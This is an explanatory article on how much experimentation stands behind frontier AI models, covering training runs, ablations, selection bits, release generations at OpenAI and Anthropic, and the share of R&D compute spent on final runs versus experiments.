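# How much search stands behind a frontier AI model: generations, training runs, experiments and bits of selection

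## What counts as search behind a model?

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of capability that anyone has reached. Most are large language models, neural networks that take in text (often images too) and write text in reply. Each is released as a single product, but before that its makers built earlier models, made trial runs, tested many small changes and kept some of them. The size of that search depends heavily on what one counts, and understanding the options requires some background in how training works.

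### Weights and stages of training

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic, and its *weights* (or parameters) are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, billions of them in a large language model. They start out random, and training gives them useful values by *gradient descent*. The training program runs the network on a batch of text, scores its predictions with a single number, the loss, and works out for every weight which way a small change would reduce that loss. It then nudges all the weights in those directions and takes the next batch. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps and $g_t$ for the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), the plainest version of the rule is

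$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t .$$

$\eta_t$ is the *learning rate*, the size of the nudge. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the loss diverges. People usually raise it at the start of training and lower it towards the end, following a plan called the learning-rate schedule.

In *pre-training* the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. *Mid-training* continues this with a much smaller mixture that has a larger share of mathematics, code and questions with answers. *Post-training* turns the resulting text predictor into something people can use. The model first imitates good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer (preference tuning), and then from rewards for answers that pass a check (reinforcement learning).

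*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the training timetable of an open model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 44 days, first on 512 GPUs and then on 1,024. Mid-training took a day and a half, an extension to longer documents took about another day, and post-training took nine days.

### Two searches, one inside the other

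Gradient descent searches through possible values of the weights and changes nothing else. The *recipe* is everything that people fix before the final run: the shape of the network, the data, the learning-rate schedule, the order of the stages and the code. The *research loop* is a slower search over recipes, in which people (or, lately, AI agents) propose a change, test it in a training run, and keep it or drop it.

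Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write part of this relation as a formula. Hyperparameters are settings that the learning algorithm does not adjust for itself, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Let $\lambda$ be a list of them, $A(\lambda)$ the model that training produces under those settings, and $\mathcal{M}$ a measure of how well the model does. The outer search then looks for a $\lambda$ with a good value of

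$$f(\lambda) = \mathcal{M}(A(\lambda)).$$

All the computation in this formula is in $A$. Evaluating $f$ once requires a full training run, which is itself an optimization. Franceschi and colleagues call this the problem's "nested nature". The gradient of $f$ usually can't be computed, so the outer search has to proceed mostly by trial and error.

The two searches also differ in how often they get feedback. Pre-training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 used 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which comes to a little under 700,000 updates, each to all the weights. The research loop gets a loss curve and some dozens of benchmark scores from the same run, and people may make a single decision based on them.

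*Selection bits* measure how much information the research loop contributes by using trial results to choose a recipe. Choosing one of $N$ equally likely candidates supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a choice among a thousand supplies at most about ten. The measure excludes what gradient descent learns from the training data and what people work out without a trial. A researcher who picks a sensible schedule from theory alone may improve the recipe a good deal but supplies no selection bits.

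### One change, from idea to final run

A *training run* is one complete execution of a training program with fixed settings, which yields one set of weights. The other units are easiest to understand by following one change through a laboratory. The change and numbers below are invented.

Suppose the current recipe lowers the learning rate smoothly until it reaches its minimum at the last step. A researcher proposes to hold the rate at its peak for nine tenths of the run and then drop it steeply. Testing this at full size would occupy most of the laboratory's chips for weeks, so she trains two small models of a billion weights each that differ only in the schedule. The pair is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure what it contributes.

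The new schedule comes out slightly ahead. But it keeps the learning rate high for longer, so the old peak rate may not suit it. She trains the small model again at three other peak rates and keeps the best of the four. This is a *hyperparameter sweep*, a set of runs that differ only in their settings, made to pick the best one. All five runs so far are also *proxy runs*, which are smaller, cheaper runs that people use to predict the result of a larger one. She then makes two more proxy runs, one with each schedule, at the full size of the planned model but on a hundredth of the tokens, and the new schedule stays ahead.

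Her colleagues now have changes of their own that passed similar tests, but nobody has tried all the changes together. The laboratory combines them in a *derisking run*, a large trial run to check whether the planned final run will work. If the loss falls as expected, the laboratory begins the *final run*, the run or chain of runs that directly produces the released model. When the laboratory later builds a new model on that recipe, it has advanced one *generation*, and it will probably keep the schedule without testing it again.

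The schedule took seven runs of its own, and it shared the derisking run and the final run with every other change. Those seven runs compared the old schedule with the new one at four peak rates, for five candidates in total. If all five were equally likely beforehand, choosing one supplied at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. Neither the number of runs nor the number of bits can be worked out from the other without knowing what the runs compared.

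Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a real case like this one. The company, which hosts and builds open models, was preparing SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Its team compared the smooth curve (cosine decay) with a schedule that holds the learning rate steady and then drops it over the last 10% or 20% of training. The steady schedule trailed until its drop began and then caught up, and all three versions finished about level. The team chose the 10% version because a steady schedule lets people extend a run without fixing its length in advance. The team then compared peak learning rates on the same size of model over 100 billion tokens. A rate of 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002 but carried more risk of instability in a long run, so the team used 0.0002 for the final run of 11 trillion tokens.

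In both cases, the team used the trials to rule out some options, then chose among the rest by judging convenience and risk rather than simply taking the best score. This is one reason to treat $\log_2 N$ as an upper bound, since it is calculated as if the trial results alone determined the choice.

Counting real runs also takes a few conventions. A single run can be both part of a sweep and a proxy run, so adding up separate tallies counts some runs twice. The final run of Olmo 3 was a chain of runs. For the 32-billion-weight model, the team made two mid-training runs in parallel and merged their weights, and for supervised fine-tuning it trained at four learning rates in parallel. The runs that led to the released weights count as the final run, and the others count as part of the sweep. Restarting from saved weights after a crash does not count as a new run. An abandoned attempt, such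 as the one for SmolLM3 that Hugging Face stopped after a trillion tokens, does not count as a training run here because it never completes, although it used plenty of computing and taught the team something.

Because runs differ so much in size, the number of runs is a poor measure of effort, and computing gives a second measure. *Research and development compute* is all the computing used to build models, including final runs, but not the computing used to serve users. The *development share* is the part that final runs do not use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that it was the larger part at all three companies they examined. The development share is also an imperfect measure of search, because it includes computing used for work such as generating synthetic training data, which may involve no choice between recipes.

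### Where the count stops

The narrowest boundary includes every run in one model's project, from the decision to build the model to its release. A wider one includes the runs behind all of a laboratory's models, including earlier generations. The widest includes the whole field's runs. In the example of the invented schedule, the researcher's seven runs fall inside all three boundaries if she tested the schedule for the current model. If the laboratory settled on the schedule two models ago, the runs count toward its line of models but not toward the current project. If she found the schedule in another company's paper, the laboratory's own count includes only any run she made to confirm it.

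This kind of inheritance is common. The SmolLM3 project lasted roughly three months, but its team started from the architecture of SmolLM2, the previous model in the family, and had already used the steady schedule successfully there. Hugging Face gives examples of the same thing between companies. The first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 from that of DeepSeek-V3. The settings of AdamW, the most widely used version of gradient descent for language models, have also barely changed. Llama 1, 2 and 3 and DeepSeek's first three versions all use the same three values.

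A model can also inherit its settings through several earlier models, so counting only the latest project's trials can miss nearly all of the search. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model of 7 billion weights whose team kept Olmo 3's hyperparameters and training configuration, with a few small changes, so that the two models would be comparable. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 had itself inherited its hyperparameters from Olmo 2 largely unchanged. The trials that settled many of those values therefore took place at least two models back.

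The project is the sensible boundary for estimating what a model cost to build, but it is too narrow for measuring how much selection went into the model's recipe, which requires counting at least the laboratory's whole line of models. The field is the most complete boundary and the hardest to use. Its total number of runs grows each time another company repeats a test, even though the repeat may add almost nothing to what anyone knows. It also includes private results, which cannot shape a rival's recipe unless word of them gets out.

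### Why people count, and what they cannot see

Much of the interest in the number of selection bits comes from a comparison with evolution. Some writers liken AI research to natural selection, and the likeness depends partly on how much selecting the research loop does. Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) rejects one version of the comparison for AGI (artificial general intelligence), in which an automated search such as gradient descent plays the part of evolution and does the real design work, while people cannot say how the result functions. Byrnes prefers to pair the genome with the code that people write, a lifetime's learning with a training run, and an adult's thinking with the trained model. Engineers then take evolution's place, designing on purpose and testing as they go, and he doubts that a slow outer search could supply more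 than dozens of bits. A low count would fit his picture, while a very high one would make the research loop look more like natural selection, though it would not show that the engineers worked without understanding.

No frontier laboratory appears to publish the number of runs behind a model. Some withhold much more basic facts. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. In a discussion of that model's pre-training, partly transcribed on the web page *GPT 4.5*, a member of the OpenAI team said "we had a number of very large de-risking runs", but the remark doesn't include a count. Denain and Wu note that companies also rarely disclose how they divide their computing. The best evidence they found came from the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai,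 which report spending on research and development compute but not the number of runs.

The remaining evidence varies in quality. Open projects such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 report measurements of some of their own runs and hours, but their models are far smaller than frontier ones. Filings and public remarks support estimates for the large companies. Arithmetic on assumed numbers, like the seven runs and 2.3 bits above, can show how the quantities are related, but it is not evidence about any actual laboratory. Even complete internal logs would establish only the number of runs. The number of bits depends on how many options people seriously considered and how far a result changed their minds, which the logs would not show.

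## How many generations of models lie behind a current one?

A current model can have anywhere from zero to several dozen generations behind it, depending on what has to change for a model to count as a new generation. The simplest method is to go by the number in the model's name. By that count, GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has five generations behind it, GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI released twenty separately named models before GPT-6.2, but it probably pre-trained no more than half of them from scratch.

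### OpenAI's line

The table has one entry for each new name in OpenAI's main line of language models. It leaves out smaller sizes, "Pro" modes that spend longer on an answer, and dated refreshes. Most of the dates come from the research group Epoch AI's model list and, from July 2026, from OpenAI's release page. The last column shows whether OpenAI pre-trained a new *base*, the network after pre-training and before post-training. This column is much less certain than the dates, because OpenAI seldom says which base it used.

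| Release | Date | New whole number | New base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | yes | yes |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | yes | yes |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | yes | yes |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | no | unclear |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | no | unclear |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | no | yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | no | probably not |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | yes |
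| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | no | probably not |
| o3 | April 2025 | no | probably not |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | probably not |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | no | probably not |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | no | probably not |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | no | probably not |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | no | probably not |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | no | yes |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | no | unclear |
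| GPT-6 | September 2026 | yes | unclear |
| GPT-6.1 | September 2026 | no | unclear |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | no | unclear |

The six whole-numbered GPT models came out over 99 months, from June 2018 to September 2026. The five gaps between them averaged about 20 months and ranged from 8 months (GPT-1 to GPT-2) to 34 (GPT-3 to GPT-4).

The 21 names make 20 steps in 101 months, an average of one every five months. Nine of those steps came after GPT-5, at about one every 52 days. At the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that the company's many releases were probably "getting hard to distinguish one from another" (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI's list also has at least sixteen OpenAI models that the table omits, including small versions, Pro modes and two open models. Adding them would bring the average below three months, but a Pro mode is hardly a new generation.

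The most useful evidence about bases is a press report. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and the releases up to GPT-5.4 all reworked older bases, though "fully" leaves room for partial retraining, such as further pre-training of an old base on newer text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats GPT-4o as the base of o1 in an estimate. That leaves seven fairly clear new bases up to GPT-5.5, or six steps in 94 months, averaging about 16 months each. If GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-6 also had new bases, there were ten, and the average falls to 11 months. Even the higher count assumes that GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 reused a base, since each followed the version before it within eleven weeks.

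Architecture gives the lowest count. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design in which an operation called attention lets the processing of each token draw on other tokens. Frontier language models still use it. If only a replacement for the transformer would start a new generation, OpenAI's whole line is one generation, more than nine years after that paper. Counting large modifications instead means deciding what is large. Three reasonable candidates are:

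- the cut to a network that reads in one direction and predicts the next token, which is the form GPT-1 took;
- mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token (one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion at a time);
- forms of attention that need less memory, such as the multi-head latent attention of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Three changes in 113 months is about one every three years. This rate illustrates the pace of the field, since OpenAI has kept the architecture of its flagship models private since GPT-4.

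### Why the whole numbers stopped meaning much

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the computing used in final training runs historically grew around a hundredfold with each whole number in the GPT series. GPT-5 broke the pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's model list gives $3.1\times10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) for GPT-3 and, as an explicitly speculative figure, $6.6\times10^{25}$ for GPT-5. That is about 200 times as much, whereas two steps of a hundredfold each would have made it 10,000 times.

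OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than before. Until then, laboratories had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so they could increase post-training several times over with little increase in total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match the performance that had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. These figures are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

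OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too many experiments and too much time under pressure from rivals, because experiments on a larger model are more expensive and take longer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who likewise describes a trade-off among pre-training, post-training and serving users.

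Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at "GPT-5". If so, a disappointing result or a change of plan can decide whether a model counts as a generation. The o-series numbers don't match its generations either, since Epoch AI's list describes o3 as the second generation and there was never an o2.

A model can also descend from more than one line. OpenAI's coding models, sold as Codex, were for a time a separate branch from its main models. Romain Huet of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), says the company merged the two with GPT-5.4, so "there's no separate coding line anymore".

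### Anthropic's line

Anthropic has a shorter history than OpenAI and numbers its models more freely. The table lists each whole version number with the date of its first model, then the later version numbers in order of release. It omits small updates to the first Claude.

| Whole number | First model | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | none counted |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 2.1 |
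| Claude 3 | March 2024 | 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 |
| Claude 5 | June 2026 | 5.1, 5.5, 5.2 |

Counting only whole version numbers gives four steps in 39 months, or about ten months per step, half the OpenAI figure. Counting all 17 version numbers gives 16 steps in 44 months, or one every 2.75 months. The 44 months end on 9 November 2026, the date that Anthropic's *Announcements* page gives for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

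Some of these names are misleading about what Anthropic trained. Anthropic released the model it now calls Sonnet 3.6 as an upgraded Sonnet 3.5. Fable 5.2 came out after Opus 5.5 because Anthropic numbers each size of model separately. Two names can also refer to one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the pair as the same model with different safeguards, and Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, reports that the next pair also shares a single underlying model. No public source identifies which Claude releases had a new base model, so any count of Anthropic's base models would be a guess.

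### Record-setting models across the field

Counting the leading models across all companies avoids the problem of names. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI lists every model since GPT-4 that beat all earlier ones on release. GPT-4 led for roughly a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. From then to June 2026 there were 17 leading models. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

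The number depends on counting any increase as a new record, even one well inside the margin of error. Claude Fable 5 missed the list in June 2026 by three tenths of a point, with 161.0 against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, though the uncertainty range of each score is more than eleven points wide. Epoch AI says that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several of the leads, which would also shorten the list. However, the list stops in June. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page for September has GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, at 166. They were released in that order, so the same rule would probably add three records, for a total of 20.

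Most of these records must come from models that companies developed in parallel, or from new post-training on an existing base, rather than from a chain of 17 or 20 generations that each learned from the last. If a new training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI supposes, a company that waited for a rival's record before starting its own run would usually see another record fall before it finished. Post-training is much faster, and took nine days for Olmo 3. Releases also come too close together for one to respond to the other. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's then-latest model.

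### What a new model inherits

A team that starts a new model usually keeps nearly everything from the old one except the weights. It keeps the recipe and the training code, in which the bugs exposed by earlier runs are already fixed. A recipe can also pass between models of the same generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained those two cheaper models with "similar methods" to GPT-6 Astra.

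Data carries over as well. Filtered text, graded answers and practice tasks for reinforcement learning all take time to build, and Epoch AI cites the shortage of good post-training data as one reason OpenAI did not scale GPT-5 further. The staff remember which ideas failed, which published recipes rarely record. The old model can also write training examples for the new one or grade the new one's answers.

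A new model usually doesn't reuse its predecessor's weights because they only fit the network they came from. Weights are large tables of numbers whose dimensions depend on how many layers the network has and how wide they are. If the new model is bigger or handles its input differently, the old tables don't match, and the team starts again from random values.

There are two main exceptions. One is a family of releases built on a single base model, as with GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 if The Next Web is right. The later release starts from weights already pre-trained on trillions of tokens, and only the later stages of training are new.

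The other is *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student does not receive the teacher's weights, but it can acquire much of what is in them. In the strict form, training minimises the gap between the two models' predictions for each next token,

$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ the student's. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities. People also use the word for something looser, in which the student simply trains on text that the teacher wrote.

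How much of a teacher model's ability a student acquires depends on the student's size. Epoch AI gives scores for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that learned from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that uses 37 billion weights at a time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The gap was smaller on a test of competition mathematics, where the smallest student scored 83.9% and R1 scored 97.3%. Epoch AI also treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled versions of the larger ones, and reports that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

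Distillation makes generations harder to count. A distilled mini model belongs to the same recipe generation as its teacher, but it can't be trained until the teacher exists. Epoch AI similarly asks whether a small model's compute total should include the training of a larger model that generated its data. It seems reasonable to treat the teacher as a parent when its outputs make up a substantial part of the student's training data, but still give both releases the same generation number.

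### How the lines merge

The distilled Qwen models descend from models at two companies, with weights from Alibaba and reasoning from DeepSeek. Recipes also spread between companies in less visible ways, when researchers publish papers, talk to friends elsewhere, or change jobs. Companies that release open weights also reveal the architecture, which is how the designs of Llama and DeepSeek-V3 reached other companies' models.

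Copying can be quick even when the original is secret. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories released reasoning models of their own within months of o1, some using several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. This may be partly because a rival's success shows that a method works, which saves the copier from trying methods that don't. The copier would then inherit some of the rival's selection without receiving any code or data.

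Companies also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, sometimes against the owner's wishes. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Goel reports that Anthropic introduced its strongest protections yet against this practice with Fable 5.2.

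Epoch AI doubts, however, that borrowing replaces a company's own search. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) could copy other companies' methods, but both still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs. A company has to check that a borrowed method works with its own data, chips and model size. The richest laboratories can also borrow from poorer ones by reading their papers and studying their open models.

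Companies build on each other's work, so no company's own list of predecessors is complete. DeepSeek's open work probably influenced current Claude and GPT models, and o1 certainly influenced DeepSeek's reasoning models. But adding up every company's releases would overstate the number of generations, because most of the companies were developing the same ideas at the same time.

### Which count suits which question

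The table gives a range for each definition, with the steps that lie behind the newest model.

| What makes a new step | Steps behind the newest model | Mean time per step | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new whole number | 5 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic | 20 and 10 months | How companies present their progress |
| A new name or version number | 20 for OpenAI (36 or more with sizes and modes), 16 for Anthropic | 5 and 3 months | How often a company can revise a product and learn from its users |
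| A newly pre-trained base | 6 to 9 for OpenAI, unknown for Anthropic | 11 to 16 months | How often a company tests a whole recipe at full size |
| A change of architecture | 0 to about 3 | 3 years or more | How much of the basic design everyone shares |
| A new record on Epoch AI's index | 17 from GPT-4 to June 2026, probably 20 by September | 7 weeks (median) | How fast the field moves |

Counting base models is the best way to start estimating how much selection has gone into a recipe, because each new base commits the company to one complete recipe and its results inform the next. Named releases also reflect choices about post-training, which companies make more often, and a count of bases alone would miss about half of OpenAI's named releases. Neither count includes models that a company finished but never released, and neither measures how many bits of selection each step supplied.

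## What share of computing goes to experiments and what share to the final run?

Final runs have used less than half of research and development compute in every recent case where outsiders could work out the split. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used between about a tenth and a quarter of it on final runs. Two well-documented open projects used 18% and less than 4%.

The company figures are estimates, made by Epoch AI for OpenAI and by Denain and Wu for the other two. The project figures are measurements. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip time behind Olmo 3. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Moshi, a 7-billion-weight model for spoken conversation built by the open-science laboratory Kyutai. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour.

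| Developer or model | Period | Final-run share | Method | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% of about $5 billion | Estimate from press reports of spending and assumed run costs | Last quarter's spending was a forecast; the cost of GPT-4.5 could be well off | Epoch AI |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% of $141 million, or 12.2% without its video models | Estimate from the prospectus and operation counts | 6.4% to 23.5% without the video models (90% interval) | Denain and Wu |
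| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% of $216 million | Estimate from the prospectus and operation counts | Wide; the total omits chips that Z.ai owns | Denain and Wu |
| Olmo 3 | Whole project | 17.8% of 8.34 million GPU-hours | Measured GPU time | Small for the hours; the total omits synthetic data | Morrison and colleagues |
| Moshi | Nine months | Under 4% of about 3 million GPU-hours | Measured from training logs | Small for the logged runs; the total omits some rented machines | López-Rauhut and colleagues |

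### From a company's accounts to a share

Epoch AI's method starts with spending. Its OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024 and journalists later described. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized", or spread, over several years' accounts. The full research bill was therefore probably larger than $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes the bill $2 billion, and added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research.

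That assumption changes the answer slightly. With a three-year spread, the total would be $6 billion and the final run's share would be 8%. If the $1 billion were the full cost, the share would be 12%. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year and was widely reported to have lost a lot of money, which fits compute spending of around $6 billion.

MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, so their totals are more reliable, though MiniMax's still looks odd. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's spending on research and development compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those three quarters plus the last quarter of 2024. Unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in late 2024, one of these totals covers a different period from the one stated. If the four-quarter total is too small,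 the true final-run share is somewhat below 22.6%.

A company pays for a model's computing before it releases the model. To decide which models each year's spending paid for, Denain and Wu therefore matched it with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases in calendar 2025. Epoch AI used roughly the same rule for OpenAI, so GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, counts among the models that the 2024 budget paid for.

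One quarter is a rough guess, since Epoch AI itself estimates that the GPT-4.5 run probably ended in September 2024, about five months before release. The choice of window matters most where spending is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million of its $216 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about $33 million for the half-year before. Moving the window by three months would change that total a great deal.

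Then comes the cost of the final runs. For most models the starting point is a count of operations, which Denain and Wu turn into dollars with

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak rate} \times u \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}.$$

The peak rate is the most operations per second the chip can do, about $9.89\times10^{14}$ for the Nvidia H800. The utilization $u$ is the fraction of that peak that a run achieves, and 3600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu assumed that $u$ was 0.15 to 0.35 for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that the price was $1.50 to $3.00.

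For example, a run of $10^{24}$ operations at a utilization of 0.25 needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The cost is $1.2 million at the most favourable ends of both ranges and $5.6 million at the least favourable.

Denain and Wu assign reinforcement learning a lower utilization, because the model spends most of the time writing answers, which uses the chips less fully than training does. Their main text gives a range of 0.05 to 0.20, but their appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10. At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the same reinforcement learning takes about three times as much chip time under the appendix's figures, which would raise the final-run share of any company that does a lot of it.

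Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's cost separately because the evidence about its chips is better than the evidence about its operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at the same hourly prices. Multiplying the middles of those ranges gives roughly $390 million of the $480 million or so that OpenAI's final runs cost in all, so the 9.6% depends mostly on this one model. The three low ends would give $130 million and the three high ends $1.2 billion, but the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

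The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the whole calculation with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Denain and Wu made 50,000 draws, each with a single utilization and a single price for all the models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in the price therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out as they would if each model had its own draw.

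For some models, the operation count is a guess. The largest guess is for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu use a median of $18 million. They find it reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training models that earn more. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share of MiniMax's total from 22.6% to 12.2%. The lower figure understates the share for the company's other models, because it excludes the video models' final runs from the numerator but keeps their experiments in the total.

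If borrowing from rivals saved a lot of experimentation, companies behind the frontier would spend relatively more on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% share fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right, since MiniMax's share is higher than the other two companies' because of a video model whose cost they know only to within a factor of ten.

### Olmo 3 stage by stage

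Two of the Olmo 3 audit's three authors work at the Allen Institute for AI, which built the model, so the audit could use the institute's own records. It counted the hours on the institute's H100 cluster, sorted them by training stage, and separated the final runs from everything else, which includes hyperparameter sweeps, failed runs, ablations and tests of data mixtures. The total covers the ordinary and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 at both sizes, 7 and 32 billion weights.

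| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating weights | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
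| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

Pre-training has the lowest share of computing spent on development because its final runs are so large. The 32-billion-weight model alone took just over a million GPU-hours. Even so, the team used more than twice as much GPU time on pre-training experiments as on the final runs.

The final mid-training runs, together with the extension to longer documents, took less than 1% of the project's hours, but the experiments behind them took 2.4 million hours, more than a third of all the development time. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to long experimentation with data recipes, the order of the data and the mixture of subjects. Another reason is probably that a team can start any number of mid-training runs from one pre-trained model, and each run lasts a day or two instead of six weeks.

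A stage can have a high development share and still involve little searching. Preference tuning had a development share of 97.1%, but the whole stage used 67,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the project. Reinforcement learning had a slightly lower development share and used about twenty times as many GPU-hours. In that stage, the model writes many long answers, averaging more than 10,000 tokens each for the reasoning versions, and a second group of chips updates the weights from the results. The team tried different reward designs, ways of generating answers and hyperparameters, and the model had to write new answers for each attempt.

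The 82.2% excludes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues counted those hours separately because an hour on those chips does not equal an hour on an H100. Energy use can be compared across chips, and their emissions figures imply that generating the data used about 2 of the 12.3 gigawatt-hours for all the computing. Final runs took 19% of the energy without the synthetic data and 16% with it.

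### Moshi by module and by purpose

The Moshi audit is more detailed about what the runs were for. López-Rauhut and colleagues received the logs of 3,534 training runs from Kyutai, along with overall totals for the ordinary language model inside Moshi. They multiplied each run's length by the number of GPUs it used and sorted the runs by purpose.

Designing Moshi and tuning its hyperparameters took 71% of the compute. Failed runs took 10%, debugging 4%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%. The final runs took less than 4%. López-Rauhut and colleagues note that Kyutai did most of the ablations and safety analyses after finishing the model, to justify design choices in a paper and prepare the release. Those later trials could inform other laboratories, but they added no selection to Moshi.

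The final run's share of the compute spent on each part of Moshi varies a lot. It was 15.5% for the language model that Moshi starts from, which has a fairly standard design. It was 3.9% for the main speech model's final pre-training run and 0.9% for the module that turns sound into tokens. Kyutai also built a speech generator to produce training data, and its share was 8% to 11% depending on the stage. This was higher than the main model's share because the generator was a variant of that model and the team had already solved most of the problems.

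López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the pattern to Moshi's novelty. Developers of ordinary language models can rely on years of published results, including formulas that predict a large model's performance from small runs. Hardly anyone had built a speech-to-speech model before, so more of Moshi's trials had to be large. Early exploration of designs alone took a quarter of the compute. They also point out that Kyutai was a new laboratory. An older one would have done some of this work during earlier projects, and those hours would not appear in the count.

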